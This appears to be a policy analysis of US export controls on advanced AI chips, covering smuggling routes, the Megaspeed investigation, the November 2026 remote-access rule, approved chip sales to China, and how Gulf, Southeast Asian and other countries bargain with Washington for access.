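Suppose a chip costs $30,000 outside China and sells for $45,000 inside it. A smuggler operating through country A has a 5% chance of losing each chip to the authorities and expects to make 0.95 × $45,000 − $30,000 = $12,750 per chip. In country B the chance is 10% and the expected profit is $10,500, so the smuggler chooses A.

Now country A signs an access deal, hires inspectors and raises the chance of a seizure tenfold, to 50%. Smuggling through A would lose $7,500 per chip, so the smuggler moves to country B, and his profit falls by less than a fifth. To stop the trade, every country he could use would have to seize more than a third of the chips smuggled through it.

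Smuggling has already moved in this way, from the Middle East to Southeast Asia after the controls of 2023. The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because smugglers need time to move and a new country may lack buyers with plausible data centres. A deal also gives the recipient a strong reason to guard its own chips. Qatar could lose most of its 300,000 chips if the first few thousand were found in Shenzhen. But it has no such reason to help prevent smuggling through other countries, such as Thailand.

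A shared regime would help most with enforcement. Singapore has said it does not enforce "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its police can act when someone lies to a supplier, which is fraud under Singaporean law, but not just because a sale breaks an American rule. Under COCOM, a forbidden sale broke the exporting country's own law, although Toshiba Machine still deceived Japanese officials with false paperwork.

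### How many chips get through

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024. Their middle figure was 140,000. That many H100s would have about as much computing power as the 35,000 GB300s that G42 later received permission to buy. The range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving from year to year.

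Court cases give firmer numbers but cover only what investigators found. At $30,000 a chip, the Texas scheme involved roughly 5,000 chips, or less than 4% of the middle estimate for 2024.

Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported that universities under American restrictions had obtained Nvidia chips. Procurement records can show that chips reached a forbidden user, but they seldom show how they got there.

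### Megaspeed

The most prominent allegations concern Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out Nvidia computing power. AsiaOne reports that it began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its current name in March 2023. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue grew from nothing to $294 million. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. That is four times Megaspeed's 2024 assets, so the figure may include later orders or chips Nvidia never delivered.

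The company's filings list two officers, both Singaporeans. A Chinese businesswoman, Alice Huang, reportedly ended an eight-month term as managing director in late 2023. But she was chief executive when American agents interviewed her in June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's government has described her as one of the company's key controllers, but a seller that checked only the listed officers would have missed her.

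The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement, quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia said the diversion claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked". Megaspeed nevertheless announced an inquiry into its own practices in November 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

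Singaporean police have looked into suspected false declarations over server purchases. They found too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Singapore has barred her from returning, and its investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

On 25 November BIS put seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, including several Megaspeed businesses. It will refuse by default any application to send them goods covered by US export law. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) says that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews'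 *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

Public evidence does not establish that Megaspeed's chips went to China. If an inspector finds every server in place, that shows nobody had moved them by that day, but Chinese customers could still have been renting them, which was generally lawful at the time. Megaspeed's ownership could matter more, because a company with a Chinese parent would have needed a licence to receive the chips.

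The case also shows how slowly the government acts compared with a seller. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed about two years after it began investigating, while Nvidia stopped selling to the company within about a month of the request for records.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its new rule nine days before the Megaspeed listing. BIS usually writes its own rules, but it said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed this one. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

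The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) first sets out a licence requirement for data centres that provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from Macau or arms-embargoed countries. The requirement applies worldwide and counts those companies' foreign subsidiaries. It depends on what the exporter knows, but "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is very likely, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by not asking.

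The threshold is a total for all such customers. The table shows how many chips it allows.

| Chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Number within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | About 757 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | About 573 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | About 333 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | About 200 |

Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so fewer than three racks reach the limit. An operator that rents 400 H200s to each of two Chinese companies exceeds the limit.

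A cluster of 757 H100s is too small to train a leading model. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision often used for training, and a well-run cluster achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, the cluster would need more than ten years to do 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a closed model's weights.

A finished model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, and a company can serve many users from separate sites. A Chinese company could in principle rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 in total, without any operator crossing the threshold. BIS adds sites together only if they are linked to share work.

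The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data centre that was above the threshold before the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. It also notes that operators cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign product, even though US law often allows this when the American share is small.

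BIS decides these applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. ByteDance, for example, would not need a licence to rent chips for selecting TikTok videos. But the same chips can train a language model, so someone has to check what the customer is running, which is harder than checking who the customer is.

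The second part of the rule requires a licence to export any quantity of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt only if the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore bring 10,000 chips into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one to import even a single server. Both must comply with the limit on renting to Chinese companies.

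American companies have more to lose in the United States than foreign companies do, and are easier to prosecute there. But the company in the Texas case was also American, so a US headquarters doesn't guarantee honesty. The exemption also favours American cloud companies over local ones, whether or not it reduces diversion.

Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI processors unless they can show otherwise. BIS has removed some of the ways that designers in countries subject to licence requirements could overcome that presumption. This makes it harder for a restricted company to have its chips made through a designer abroad.

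A Chinese company gains nothing by moving its rented computing from Malaysia to India, because the limit applies in both. But the licence requirement covers five countries, so smugglers should still have an incentive to route chips through others. BIS can add those countries to the requirement, but it will usually learn of a new smuggling route only after chips have passed through it.

BIS also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a move to a less favourable country group. Making these threats requires Washington to give up less than promising chips does. The threats could persuade a government to tighten its controls without an access deal, but they would not give its customs service any staff or legal powers it lacks.

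### The chips Washington approved for China

On 8 December 2025, the day the Justice Department announced the guilty pleas in Texas, President Trump said he would allow approved customers in China to buy H200s, the model the smugglers had been exporting.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into its regulations in January 2026. It would consider licences for chips that fell below 21,000 in total processing performance and below a limit on memory speed. The H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both conditions. Besides the sales cap and the customer checks, BIS requires exporters to show that sales to China will not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before export. Exporters must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

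The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the results on 19 November 2026, the day the remote-access rule took effect. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), BIS had approved 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers. Tencent and ByteDance, with their subsidiaries, could each buy 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. Alibaba, DiDi and Kuaishou could each buy 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000.

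The records are dated 11 May and mark the chips as "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia has reportedly said it stopped shipping H200s to China despite having some licences. The records therefore show what Washington was willing to allow, but not how many chips China received.

The approvals cover 879,000 chips, more than six times the middle estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. If all were H200s, their combined total processing performance (TPP) would be about 13.9 billion, more than six times the amount approved for G42 in November 2025.

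The way BIS reviews licences also produces some odd results for a Chinese company.

| What the company wants | BIS's policy |
|---|---|
| H200s for its own use in China | Case by case, with conditions |
| GB300s for its own use in China | Refusal by default |
| H200s for a subsidiary in Malaysia | Refusal by default |
| Computing rented abroad, above the threshold | Case by case |
| Computing rented abroad, below the threshold | No licence needed |

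Tencent may therefore have a better chance of getting H200s in Shenzhen than in Kuala Lumpur, even though American inspectors could visit the chips more easily in Kuala Lumpur. It could also apply to rent GB300s abroad, although BIS would normally refuse to let it buy them.

BIS says the sales support American leadership in AI, and that the conditions on them protect American supply and stop China from overtaking the United States in computing power. When BIS changed the policy, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said export controls should "evolve with changes in technology". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had argued in 2025 that selling China a weaker chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Legal sales may also reduce smuggling of the chip models they cover, since a licensed company has little reason to pay a smuggler's premium.

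Critics reply that these are the wrong buyers. The House committee, led by the Republican Brian Mast, stressed that the Pentagon lists some of them, including Alibaba and Tencent, as Chinese military companies. Requiring a buyer to screen its remote users offers little reassurance if the buyer itself is the concern. China could also use American chips while it develops its own, in which case the dependence Lutnick described would be temporary.

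In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the remote-access rule on 16 November by saying that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That claim is defensible if it refers only to the newest chips. Washington could say that it consistently applies the principle that China may have older chips with American permission and nobody may pass it newer ones.

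But the remote-access threshold applies to computing power from chips of any age. A Malaysian operator needs a licence to rent 800 H200s to Tencent, while BIS gave Nvidia permission to sell Tencent 75,000 chips, nearly a hundred times the threshold. The operator could also apply for a licence, but until it gets one, Malaysia has to enforce a limit that makes its own companies lose business, while an American company has permission to supply the same customer directly.

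## How third countries compete for access

Third countries, which neither supply most AI chips nor are the target of the controls, often want the same scarce chips as their neighbours. Each government therefore has a reason to offer Washington more than its rivals do, and all of them can end up conceding more for the same share. The Gulf states' growing investment pledges roughly fit this pattern. Southeast Asia fits it less well. Malaysia copied American chip controls into its own rules, but in November 2026 it came under the same licence requirement as Singapore, which says it does not enforce other countries' controls.

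### Two buyers and ten units of chips

The earlier bargaining model had one buyer. Suppose now that countries A and B both want chips, and that Washington has ten units to allocate, each worth 1 to the country that gets it. Each country can make a low offer, with concessions that lower its payoff by 1, or a high offer, with concessions that lower it by 3. If the offers match, each country gets five units. If one country offers more, it gets eight units and the other gets two. The table shows each country's payoff after concessions.

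| | B makes a low offer | B makes a high offer |
|---|---|---|
| A makes a low offer | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| A makes a high offer | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B offers low, A gets 4 from a low offer and 5 from a high one. If B offers high, A gets 1 from a low offer and 2 from a high one. A high offer is therefore always better for A, and by the same reasoning for B. Both offer high and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had offered low. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each country still receives five units of chips, but together they lose 6 through their concessions instead of 2.

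The race depends on how many more chips a higher offer wins. Raising a low offer to a high one costs 2 and wins three more units. If the higher bidder got only six units and the lower bidder four, raising the offer would win one more unit, so neither country would do it. If supply were ample, raising the offer would win nothing, because each country could get all the chips it wanted with a low offer.

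A published standard also ends the race. If Washington gives five units to any country that meets a requirement, and meeting it uses up one unit, no country gains by offering more and each ends up with four. But the standard can be demanding. If meeting it uses up three units, each country is left with two, as in the race, though it at least knows in advance what it must give up.

The two countries could also bargain jointly and agree to make low offers. Each would then be tempted to cheat, because a high offer would raise its own result from 4 to 5. The agreement can still hold if they expect to deal with Washington repeatedly. Cheating gains 1 now, but if the other country responds with high offers from then on, the cheater gets 2 instead of 4 in every later round. Keeping the agreement is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is always better than one in three. But each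 country must be able to see what the other has offered, and the Gulf governments have kept the full texts of their deals secret.

Officials can make chips scarce even when production is sufficient. Washington approved far more computing power for China within about six months than for G42 and Humain in November 2025, so it could have approved more for the Gulf.

Countries that need no licence do not have to compete for access. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies, almost as many as Qatar's ceiling allows. South Korea had not negotiated a chip quota, although it was promising large investments in return for lower tariffs.

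### The Gulf states' pledges

Saudi Arabia made the first offer in January 2025, promising to invest $600 billion in the United States. The UAE promised $1.4 trillion in March, and Qatar agreed to its $1.2 trillion economic partnership when President Trump visited in May. In November, the day before Washington approved Humain's chips, Saudi Arabia raised its pledge to almost $1 trillion.

This roughly matches the prediction from the example, but rivalry is not the only explanation. Trump had publicly asked the Saudis in January to round their figure up to $1 trillion, so they may have been responding to him more than to the UAE. All three governments also wanted American arms and protection, which they valued long before they wanted AI chips.

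Buyers can also raise their pledges at little cost if nobody expects them to pay in full. Qatar's partnership would be worth more than five years of the country's output, which is roughly $220 billion a year. When a high offer costs a buyer little more than a low one, the competition harms buyers less than in the example, and Washington gains less from it.

Larger or earlier offers did not always win approval for more chips. G42 and Humain got equal numbers, and Qatar came last but got the largest published ceiling of the three. Chip production had grown by then, and Washington may have become less cautious after its first two deals, so waiting did not obviously reduce the number of chips Qatar was allowed. But its neighbours got a head start of at least a year in building data centres.

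If the security terms of the Gulf deals are as similar as the U.S. Commerce Department says, the three states can do little to outbid each other on security and would have to compete mainly on money and political favours.

The draft rule that BIS withdrew in March 2026 would also have made investment a condition of access. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes this "matching investment" requirement as an attempt to extend the pattern of the Gulf deals worldwide. The draft would have replaced competition between countries with an expensive standard. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration national security official, objected that such broad licence requirements suggested Washington wanted leverage over allies more than security. The Fudan analysis also warns that American officials might use inspections to largely control data centres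 that host countries own. This is a Chinese view of an American policy, but governments elsewhere have similar concerns about sovereignty.

### Five countries under the same requirement

Southeast Asian countries attracted data centres by staying open to both the United States and China. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, describes the region's appeal as a neutral place where American computing could meet Chinese demand. Malaysia alone has drawn nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Johor, the state next to Singapore, has more than 8,500 megawatts of capacity planned or under construction.

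The licence requirement of November 2026 threatened this business in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. None of the five governments is known to have refused to cooperate, but their responses differed.

Singapore defended its reputation by saying that it did not condone companies using their links with the country to get around other countries' laws, according to a government statement quoted in Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026). It also began discussing the scope of the rule with American officials. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) reports that the government was looking for ways to give Singaporean companies, and legitimate foreign ones based there, "trusted access" to advanced chips. Such an arrangement could give Singapore an advantage over its neighbours.

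Thailand was the most openly accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country had been prepared for the rule and did not want to be a hub for moving American goods to China, and she promised to scrutinise data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect them. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI and found server racks without chips.

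Brazil said only that it was monitoring developments closely, according to Gibson (2026), in *US chip crackdown drags Southeast Asia, Brazil into AI fight*.

Malaysia has both complied and resisted. Two days after BIS announced the rule, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysia wanted clarification about licences and about renting computing to others. He promised to inform all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had officially explained the requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia ordered the approved projects not to do any business with them, including hosting them or leasing them capacity.

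Johari then asked Washington for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. He told parliament that Malaysia could hardly enforce the rules without knowing who was buying them. According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), neither regulators nor customs officials had complete records. The request was reasonable, but it also meant that Malaysia had approved 117 projects without knowing who was importing their most sensitive equipment.

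Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set out the limits of this cooperation on 1 December. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports him saying that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but would reject any that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He had told Trump this at a recent meeting in Manila. That condition concerns chips made in Malaysia, whereas the November rule concerns AI chips brought into the country, so the two governments seem to be negotiating about more than the published rule.

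Nigel Green, who runs the financial advisory firm deVere, expects the countries that settle their position with Washington fastest to attract most of the next round of data centres. Investors want to know they can fill a building worth several billion dollars before they pay for it. If he is right, the five countries are competing for investment as well as chips, and would keep competing even if chips were plentiful. A country that settled second could lose projects to its neighbour for decades. But Green gives no data on how investors have responded to earlier rules, and the exemption for American companies means that many projects can go ahead without any new agreement.

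So far Washington has not given better access to countries that offer more in return. Malaysia had promised to follow American export controls and had required permits for re-exporting AI chips since July 2025, but it got the same treatment as Singapore. Countries may now begin to compete for access, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides licences case by case and could treat one country's applications better than another's.

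### What China offers

China can give these countries an alternative to American terms. Its offer combines Huawei's AI chips, models that anyone can download, loans for data centres and a new international organisation. Chinese companies also bring customers, which may be worth more to a Malaysian data centre operator than Chinese chips. CSIS noted in early 2025 that DayOne, a data centre company that began as part of the Chinese company GDS, was adding 415 megawatts in Malaysia by 2026 and leasing much of it to ByteDance.

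Chips are the weakest part of China's offer. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) compares Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The Huawei site has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Although two sites are too few to measure the gap between the countries, the comparison suggests that Huawei would struggle to supply a foreign campus on the scale planned in Abu Dhabi.

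Huawei's early attempts to export were small. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the company would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would stay in China. He had an interest in playing down a competitor, but Bloomberg's reporting the next month supported him. It found that Huawei was offering buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand a few thousand of its older chips and had not yet completed a sale.

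Buyers also face a legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that companies using certain Huawei Ascend chips might be breaking American law, because Huawei had probably made the chips in violation of US export controls. The warning relied on General Prohibition 10, which Fudan University says bans dealing in an item when one knows, or has reason to know, of a violation involving it. BIS first announced that using the chips "anywhere in the world" broke its rules, then softened the wording. Even the softer version gives a company that also needs Nvidia's chips good reason to be careful about using Huawei's.

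The gap matters less for running models than for training them. TechNode reported in December 2026 that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Most third countries want AI mainly for uses such as public services, translation and business software, and do not plan to train leading models. Less efficient chips may suffice for them if they can get enough of them.

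China's models are much easier to obtain. The best models with publicly available weights are Chinese, and they are only months behind the leading American ones. A country can download one for free and run it on American chips, so it does not have to choose a single supplier for everything. Neither Washington nor Beijing can take the model back, which limits how much influence China gains. A government that builds its services around Chinese models may still come to rely on Chinese developers for updates and technical help.

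Chinese loans can make a data centre affordable for a government that cannot match the Gulf's investment pledges. In 2021 Senegal opened a national data centre built with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment, and its president planned to move all government data there. It was an ordinary data centre, not one built for tens of thousands of AI chips, but it shows how China can win a country as a customer before AI computing becomes important to that country.

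The United States now offers its own packages. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited companies to propose exports under the American AI Exports Program and gave them 90 days from 1 April to apply. Some groups of companies would offer a complete system, from chips to applications, to any approved buyer. Others would form around a single project and supply only the parts it needs, which could suit a country that has already built part of its system with Chinese equipment.

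In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and President Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. The organisation's stated aims include common rules and help for poorer countries. American access deals do not give the buyer a say in the rules, so membership could appeal to governments that resent terms set by the United States. But the organisation would not by itself supply chips, and members could keep buying from Nvidia, so joining would be weak evidence of alignment with Beijing.

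In the earlier bargaining model, a rival offer limits what Washington can demand, even if the buyer never accepts it. China's chip exports are limited, so a Chinese offer gives little leverage to a state that wants hundreds of thousands of chips, as the Gulf states do. It gives more leverage to a government that wants a few thousand chips, a free model and a loan.

### Malaysia's Huawei project

Malaysia tested how far it could use the Chinese alternative. On 19 May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, announced that the country would be the first to run AI servers based on Huawei's Ascend chips on a national scale. She said Malaysia would install 3,000 units by 2026 and DeepSeek would provide a model.

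David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, publicly cited the announcement as evidence that a complete Chinese AI system had arrived. The next day Teo's office told Bloomberg that it was retracting her remarks about Huawei, but did not explain why. Malaysia's trade ministry then described the project as a private venture that the government had neither developed nor endorsed. Huawei said that it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any.

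The announcement came six days after BIS's warning about Ascend chips, while Malaysia was negotiating with Washington over tariffs. The timing suggests Malaysia gave way to American pressure, or to the fear of it. But no public evidence shows that an American official made a threat, and the minister may have overstated the government's role in a private project. The retraction left private companies free to work with Huawei at their own risk.

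If Malaysia was threatening to use Huawei hardware to improve its bargaining position, it did not maintain the threat long enough to gain anything. An alternative is credible only if the country might really use it. Three thousand Huawei units could not have replaced the American chips planned for Malaysia's data centres, and pursuing them might have put access to those chips at risk.

Since then Malaysia has hedged more cautiously, following American rules on American technology while staying open to Chinese business. The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties* (2026) quotes Anwar as saying that Malaysia will comply if Washington bars an American company from exporting to China, but will continue to work with Chinese companies. He denied leaning towards either power, although he found Beijing generally easier to deal with. He also wanted foreign investors to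 pay for government help in protecting their supply chains.

Greg Poling of CSIS told CNA that companies in the region would find the choice between the United States and China "progressively harder" until they had to decide. The November rule does not yet force that choice, according to EconoTimes, because it requires licences for particular shipments and uses but does not require companies to leave the Chinese market. A Malaysian operator can keep its Chinese tenants if it stays below the computing threshold, gets a licence or uses chips that US law does not cover.

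### Countries without a deal

A country without a deal may still get plenty of chips. Chip exports to most countries outside the groups of concern need no licence, so an investor put off by the paperwork in Malaysia could build in India. In the five listed countries, American cloud companies can import chips under the exemption, and local businesses can rent from them. Brazil could therefore have a large AI industry without an agreement with Washington, but foreign companies might own most of the computers.

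Local operators in these countries have the most to lose, because they need licences that their American competitors do not. The Gulf deals address this problem by providing chips for national companies. These deals may make renting from Microsoft or Google look like a poor substitute to governments that want control over their own computing.

Poorer countries have little to offer in exchange for access. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only about 30 countries hosted data centres specialised for AI. A country without reliable electricity gains little from permission to buy 100,000 chips, and it cannot promise to invest in American data centres. In the two-buyer example, such a country could not afford even the low offer. Loans and technical help would benefit it more than a licence, and Chinese finance faces the least competition from access deals in countries like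 this.

### Bargaining together

In December 2026 Malaysia tried to organise a common response to US chip restrictions among the members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar had begun discussions with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and hoped to raise the matter with Indonesia's president. Anwar said a common position "strengthens our arguments when dealing with other countries". Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) describes negotiations with the leaders of several ASEAN members.

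The neighbours have some bargaining power. Malaysia alone does about 13% of the world's chip testing and packaging, and American companies have committed to large projects there, including a $15 billion one by Google. If the four listed ASEAN countries all offered the same checks on data centres and refused to promise more, the US government could not easily get them to outbid each other.

But their interests differ. Singapore wants trusted access for companies based there, Malaysia wants to protect Chinese investment, and Thailand has already promised closer scrutiny. ASEAN makes decisions by consensus, and several of its members are not covered by the new requirement and could gain if investors left Malaysia. Brazil is not in ASEAN. Each listed country would also be tempted to settle separately, particularly if Green is right about the advantage of being first. It is too early to tell whether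 the talks will produce more than a joint statement.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at Davos in January 2026 that when middle powers negotiate with a dominant power one at a time, "we compete with each other to be the most accommodating." He wanted democracies to cooperate on AI so they would not have to choose between great powers and giant cloud companies.

The European Union has gone further in pooling money. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Most European countries would struggle to pay for a site of that size alone, and a joint buyer may get better prices and earlier deliveries. Pooling demand helps Europe compete for scarce chips, but the chips would probably still come from American companies, so Europe would remain exposed to changes in American export rules.

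A group of countries could become more independent by sharing chips, engineers and openly available models to build a mid-level AI system. CSIS thought the AI Diffusion Rule might encourage this "Third Way". It is easier now that openly available models are close to the leading ones. Independent chip production is much harder, because the group would still need ASML's machines, TSMC's factories or years to build replacements. Even a mid-level system would give members a better alternative if negotiations failed than they have when they negotiate separately.

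### The case for competition

Competition for access can improve security if countries compete by guarding chips better. In the two-buyer example, every concession is a loss to the buyer, but stronger customs checks and better data centre security can also benefit the buyer. If a high offer lowers a country's payoff by 3 but brings it security benefits worth 2, the net loss is only 1. Both countries could then make high offers and still end up with 4 each. Investment pledges and trade concessions unrelated to chips don't bring this security benefit.

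Malaysia's export permits are the best evidence for this view. On 14 July 2025, ten days after Bloomberg reported that Washington was drafting chip limits for Malaysia and Thailand, Malaysia began requiring permits for exporting high-performance American AI chips. According to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025), exporters had to notify the government at least 30 days in advance. The requirement also covers chips that only pass through the country. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that Malaysia largely adopted the American definitions of controlled chips, including the use of total processing performance.

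In an October letter to the commerce secretary, the Republican senator Tom Cotton (2025) wrote that Malaysian officials were strengthening their controls "to ensure continued access to advanced U.S. chips". He wanted the US government to help them find out who really owned new data centre companies. He also suggested faster customs clearance for chips with built-in protection against diversion. Faster clearance would reward a specific security measure, and every country that adopted it could receive the same benefit without having to offer more than its neighbours.

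Malaysia has kept its permit system and formally notified other governments of it in July 2026, as the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) records. The permits are based on Malaysian law, so Malaysian officials can act without having to enforce an American rule. Singapore cannot do this when a company resells chips without lying to its supplier.

But the rules may be weaker than they first appeared. In *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners interprets the 30-day notice requirement as applying only when the chips might be used in connection with weapons of mass destruction. If so, an exporter with no reason to suspect such a use would not have to give notice. The permits also cover only chips that leave Malaysia, not those that Chinese companies rent inside the country. More than a year after Malaysia introduced the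 permits, its trade minister was still asking Washington who was importing the chips.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from competition. Malaysia tightened its controls after reports that Washington might restrict its access to chips, and that threat was a reason to act even if no neighbour wanted the same chips. A published standard backed by the same threat might have worked as well. Washington also weakened the incentive to tighten controls when it imposed the same requirement on Malaysia and Singapore, since a government that sees no reward for tightening its rules has less reason to do so again.

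Competition has probably helped spread computing capacity in the Gulf, where each of the three governments wanted a national AI company and was willing to pay for one. In Southeast Asia, by contrast, Malaysia attracted most of its data centre investment while companies there could buy chips without a licence, and its government did not have to compete with other governments in Washington for them. While chips remain scarce, a larger share for one country leaves fewer for others.

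## Whether separate deals can grow into a coalition

The United States has also tried to connect its separate partners. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group focused on AI supply chains, and by August 2026 it had 25 signatories. They include countries that buy American chips, such as the UAE and Qatar, and countries whose companies make essential equipment, such as the Netherlands and Japan. But the members have not agreed on common export controls, and there is little public evidence that joining has improved any country's access to chips.

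### What the founders signed

Seven countries signed the founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by the Australian Department of Industry, is short and general. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to work together on everything AI needs, from minerals and electricity to chips and data centres. They also intend to cooperate on investment security and on enforcing "our respective policies" to protect sensitive technology, which means each government keeps its own policies.

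The passage closest to an access deal is a promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", which covers the full range of AI technology. It doesn't state a number of chips or define who counts as trusted.

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* contains a tougher version of the declaration, possibly an earlier draft, in which members would protect their technology from "countries or entities of concern" and build only networks free from those countries' control. The signed text has neither commitment. The UAE, whose phone companies still work with Huawei, could sign it without changing anything, but could hardly have kept to the tougher version without replacing Chinese equipment.

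### How the membership grew

A country joins Pax Silica when its representative signs the declaration. Norway became the fifteenth signatory on 6 May 2026, when its ambassador to the United States signed, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). The declaration has no entry requirements, whereas in the 1980s countries outside COCOM had to build an export control system before the United States would ease their licensing.

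Qatar and the UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, said at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that he was looking for partners with "unique capabilities". India signed in February, on the last day of an AI summit in Delhi. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026) describes this as sooner than expected.

The UAE, India and Singapore were all in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026), they objected to a scheme that would keep them at least a generation behind the leaders. In Pax Silica they sign the same text as Japan and Britain, so they are at least formally equal.

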